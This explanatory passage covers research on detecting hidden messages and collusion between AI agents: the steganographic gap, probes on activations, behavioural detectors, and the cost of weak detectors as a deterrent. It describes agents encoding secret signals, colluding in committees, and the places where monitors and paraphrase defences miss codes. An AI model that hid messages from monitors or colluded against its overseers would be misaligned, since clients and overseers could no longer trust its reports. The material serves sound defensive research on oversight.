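Anwar and colleagues measure the *usable information* in a message by how much the message can improve a reader's decisions, given what that reader is able to do. For example, a client who reads only English can't use a report in French, even if it contains everything worth knowing about a supplier.

Let $Y$ be the correct answer to some question, $X$ what the reader already knows, and $Z$ the message. The reader can use any decision rule $d$ from a set $V$, which reflects its abilities and any secret code it knows. A score $u(Y,c)$ rates the answer $c$. Without the message, the reader's best average score is

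$$U_V(Y\mid X) = \max_{d\in V}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,u(Y,d(X))\,].$$

Usable information is the amount by which the message raises this score:

$$I_V(Z) = U_V(Y\mid X,Z) - U_V(Y\mid X).$$

An auditor then compares two readers. The *receiver* is the agent that may know the code. The *sentinel* is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know it. The *steganographic gap* is the difference in what they can use, and the normalized gap expresses it as a share of what the receiver can use:

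$$\Delta = I_{\text{rec}} - I_{\text{sen}}, \qquad \tilde\Delta = \frac{\Delta}{I_{\text{rec}}} = 1 - \frac{I_{\text{sen}}}{I_{\text{rec}}}.$$

Suppose the receiver and the sentinel must each judge whether a supplier is good, and each is right 50% of the time without the report. With the report, the receiver is right 80% of the time and the sentinel 60%. The usable information is 30 percentage points for the receiver and 10 for the sentinel, so the gap is 20 points and the normalized gap is 20/30, or two thirds.

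A single report can't establish a gap. If the auditor tests both readers on 100 reports and their mistakes are independent, chance typically moves the measured gap by about 6 points, so it is an unlikely explanation for a 20-point gap. With only 10 reports, chance would typically move the gap by about 20 points.

In the supplier example, the gap separates some situations but not others.

| What the scouting agent does | Partner's accuracy | Sentinel's accuracy | Gap |
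|---|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Always writes "good" and secretly tells the partner the truth | 100% | 50% | 50 points |
| Always writes "good" and hides nothing | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

A gap of zero is therefore no evidence that the open report is honest. To judge honesty, the auditor has to check the sentinel's accuracy, which measures how much a reader without the code can learn. In an information collapse, the sentinel's accuracy would fall while the partner's stayed high. Because the sentinel may still understand more than the client does, an auditor concerned with human readers can follow Anwar and colleagues' suggestion to use people, or models with roughly human comprehension, as sentinels.

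The older definition, based on text alone, is a special case. Suppose the task is to decide whether a message has hidden content, half of all messages do, and the receiver always knows which ones. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the distributions of messages without and with hidden content, and let $T = \tfrac12\sum_m |P(m)-Q(m)|$ be the distance between them. The sentinel's best possible accuracy is $(1+T)/2$, so the normalized gap is $1-T$. If the two distributions are identical, the gap is 1, its maximum.

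Statistical tests of text usually detect short hidden messages less reliably than long ones. The steganographic gap depends on how much the hidden content matters for the decision, so even a single bit about a supplier's quality can produce a very large gap.

### Experiments with planted codes

Models had shown only early signs of hiding messages on their own, so Anwar and colleagues planted codes and checked whether the gap revealed them. In most of these tests, the same model wrote the text and later used it, as when a model reasons in writing before answering.

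The simplest test used Qwen2.5-14B's reasoning about math problems, exam questions and coin-flip puzzles. The receiver saw the original reasoning. The sentinel, an identical model, saw a copy in which a letter-shifting cipher had scrambled a varying share of the words. The normalized gap rose smoothly from 0 when no words were scrambled to 1 when all were.

In a second test, models learned to track a coin through a series of flips while writing code words for heads and tails. For a model with four code words, the normalized gap was 0.92 when the sentinel had learned none of them, 0.29 when it had learned two, and close to zero when it had learned the same code. For a model with two code words and a sentinel that had learned neither, the gap was 0.70. The sentinel was also missing two words in the 0.29 case, so the number of missing words alone doesn't determine the gap. Sentinels that reasoned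 for longer worked out the two-word code more often, and the gap shrank.

The strongest model is not necessarily the best sentinel. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 2,000 to 6,000 examples of enciphered reasoning about programs with a secret trigger, then asked various models to recover the trigger. The gap grew with more training, but was smaller for sentinels based on GPT-4.1 than on the newer GPT-5. Models from the same family may have similar tendencies that help them read each other's codes.

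The broadest test used summaries of loan applications. The correct decision depended on the applicant's nationality, which the summaries never mentioned, and the financial facts alone were enough to get only about 70% of decisions right. Six codes hid the nationality in the layout, wording or content of the summaries. Over 1,000 summaries per code, the receiver was always right and the sentinel was right 48% to 74% of the time, a gap of at least 26 points for every code.

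One of the largest gaps, 52 points, was partly spurious because the summaries' unfamiliar style led the sentinel to approve almost everything. When the researchers asked it to rewrite each summary in its own style first, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65% and the gap fell to about 35 points.

Anthropic has also tested for hidden messages by paraphrasing a model's reasoning and checking whether other models learn less from the paraphrase than from the original. Anwar and colleagues found that a light paraphrase did not completely remove five of their six codes, while a heavier one damaged the content of 16% of summaries. A paraphrase test can therefore miss a code, or falsely detect one when the paraphrase loses content.

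The measure also does not detect signals that anyone can read. In another loan experiment, a model learned to signal the right decision by making its summaries positive or negative in tone. The receiver and an untrained sentinel both decided correctly 88% of the time, so the gap was not positive.

### What the gap can miss

The result depends on the question the auditor asks. The letter-shifting cipher leaves digits unchanged, so a sentinel could still solve math problems from the numbers, and the gap on those problems was near zero. The gap was large when the question was whether the model had mentioned being tested, because the same sentinel often missed such remarks in cipher. Anwar and colleagues proved that for any finite list of questions, some hidden message produces no gap on those questions but produces one on another. The client in the supplier example has an obvious question to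 ask, but an auditor looking for unspecified harm does not.

A gap can also arise because the sentinel is less capable than the receiver. If the receiver is better at interpreting contracts, it will get more out of a long, honest report. A weaker sentinel can also make the gap too small. When Qwen2.5-3B served as sentinel for the 14B model, some gaps were negative because the weaker model benefited more from readable reasoning. Anwar and colleagues recommend using several sentinels of different ability. A gap that persists with the most capable ones is stronger evidence of a code.

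Some effects don't appear in the tested decisions, because the partner may act on a message only weeks later, or the message may help only when combined with a fact that the test leaves out. The auditor needs copies of the messages, a receiver that answers as well as it can, and a setting where the receiver's answers have no real consequences. A firm that runs both agents can usually arrange most of this, but a client who receives reports from other firms' agents usually can't.

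### Reading the agents' internal activity

A firm that runs its own agents can also examine their *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. A *probe* is a small classifier that learns to recognize a property of the model from these numbers. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained probes on committees of four agents, two of which had instructions to steer the vote secretly. They scored each agent and combined the scores, for example by taking the highest or by comparing the top two with the other two.

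The results are given as *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen colluding group gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On committees that discussed new subjects, the best methods reached 1.00 with all four open-weight models tested. On a blackjack game that wasn't used to train the probes, where one player signaled the card count to another through innocent-sounding table talk, the best method for each model reached 0.99 or 1.00. A Claude Sonnet judge given only the transcripts and some examples of collusion from the committees caught 11 of 20 cases.

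The probes were weaker on other unfamiliar tasks, such as code review and stock promotion. The best method scored between 0.72 and 0.93, depending on the model. With Llama-3.1-70B, the probes caught only 38% of colluding groups at a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms. In groups of eight Qwen agents, the scores on these tasks fell to between 0.42 and 0.74.

Detection was also poor when nobody had told the agents to collude. Rose and colleagues used a setting much like Cahyono's, in which agents approved each other's work although their messages were too short to check it. The AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.73. Agents put the coordination into words in only 2 of the 229 rounds with improper approvals, so a monitor that reads text would have found little evidence of it. Some of these approvals may have been bad judgment instead of collusion.

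### Recognizing an instruction or a decision

One reason for the uneven results is that every colluding agent in the training data had an instruction to collude and no honest agent did, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the instruction. To test this, Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, added agents that received the same instruction and refused it. A probe trained by the earlier method could not tell colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). A new probe, whose honest training examples included refusers, separated the two groups perfectly. But the new probe's AUROC fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction from the text and scored the same messages again.

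Mohsin and Rahman also gave every agent the instruction and let each one choose whether to join. A probe trained on these choices can't rely on the instruction, because every agent received it. The probe separated joiners from refusers in new scenarios with an AUROC of 0.98, and colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73 when the instruction was removed. The decision to collude therefore leaves some trace in the activations, but a detector has to find it without raising many false alarms. The table shows how well several detectors performed before the committee voted, on 1,000 attempts at collusion and 1,900 honest groups.

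| Detector | Attempts caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|
| Probe trained by Rose and colleagues' method | 6% |
| Classifier based on word counts | 20% |
| Language model as judge (the better of two) | 25% |
| Probe trained with refusers, which mostly recognizes the instruction | 86% |
| Probe trained on free choices and extra honest examples | 45% |

Detection depends heavily on whether the test is run before or after the vote. After the vote, simply checking for votes for the colluders' option gave an AUROC of 0.99, but this rule can't work before votes are cast. Detectors that read text also had little evidence before the vote, because in 57% of attempts no colluder had publicly argued for the group's secret choice by then.

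A probe that recognizes instructions can still be useful, for instance for detecting an instruction that an outsider has slipped into an agent's input. Probes also responded to collusion that came from further training instead of an instruction, but the old thresholds no longer worked. The probe trained with refusers flagged every group with colluding agents, but also 21–28% of the honest groups. The probe trained on free choices raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the colluding groups. Changing the task also raised the false alarm rate. When Mohsin and Rahman moved the probe trained with refusers from committees to code review, a threshold set for 1% false alarms produced 2.5%, and the reverse move produced 4%.

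In these committees, the colluders used a private channel that the monitor couldn't see, so they didn't need to hide messages in their public statements. The blackjack experiment is closer to the supplier example, but it included only 20 games with collusion and 20 without.

### When only behavior is visible

Firms whose agents meet in a market can't read each other's activations. For such cases, Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, proposes a detector that uses only messages, tool use, timing and outcomes. It estimates how strongly an agent's messages are related to outcomes, such as who wins an auction, across many runs. It then shuffles which outcomes are paired with which agents and recalculates. Without coordination, the relationship should be about as strong in the real data as in the shuffled data.

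The detector combines several signals of this kind and sets its threshold so that only a chosen share of honest runs would exceed it. It therefore needs samples of honest behavior, just as detection based on text needs samples of innocent text. Those samples have to include situations in which honest agents act alike because they are responding to the same news.

Ghanem argues that below some rate of hidden communication, no detector of this kind can do better than chance. The paper proposes an experiment to find that rate but does not yet include a measurement. Such a limit would concern the client in the supplier example, because the scouting agent needs to send only one bit per report.

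### What a weak detector is worth

Suppose a firm receives 10,000 reports, of which 1% carry hidden messages. Its detector has the same rates as the probe trained on free choices: it catches 45% of the reports with hidden messages and flags 1% of the honest ones. It therefore flags 45 reports with hidden messages and 99 honest ones, so only about 31% of the reports it flags carry hidden messages.

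The detector can still deter hidden messages, because the earlier condition for deterrence depends on the difference between the two rates, here 44 percentage points, and not on how common hidden messages are. A penalty of about 2.3 for each alarm is enough to make the scouting agent report honestly. Without a detector, the expected penalty for hidden signaling would be zero.

An honest agent loses only 0.023 per report on average, but that loss falls entirely on the few agents that trigger an alarm. Each of their penalties is larger than the average gain from an honest report. In the example, more than two thirds of the penalties fall on honest reports. This share rises as the penalty deters more hidden signaling, and if hidden signaling stops completely, every remaining alarm is false.

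The client can avoid punishing honest agents by treating an alarm as a reason to audit the open report. If the audit shows that the supplier is as good as the report claimed, the agent is not penalized. An agent that sends a hidden message along with a false report faces a 45% chance of an audit, so a penalty of about 2.2 for a proven lie deters it. When all reports are honest, the client audits 1% of the favorable ones. If it chose reports to audit at random at that rate, the penalty needed to deter lying would be 100. If the false-alarm rate drifts to 4% on unfamiliar reports, the client has to run four times as many audits, but honest agents are still not penalized.
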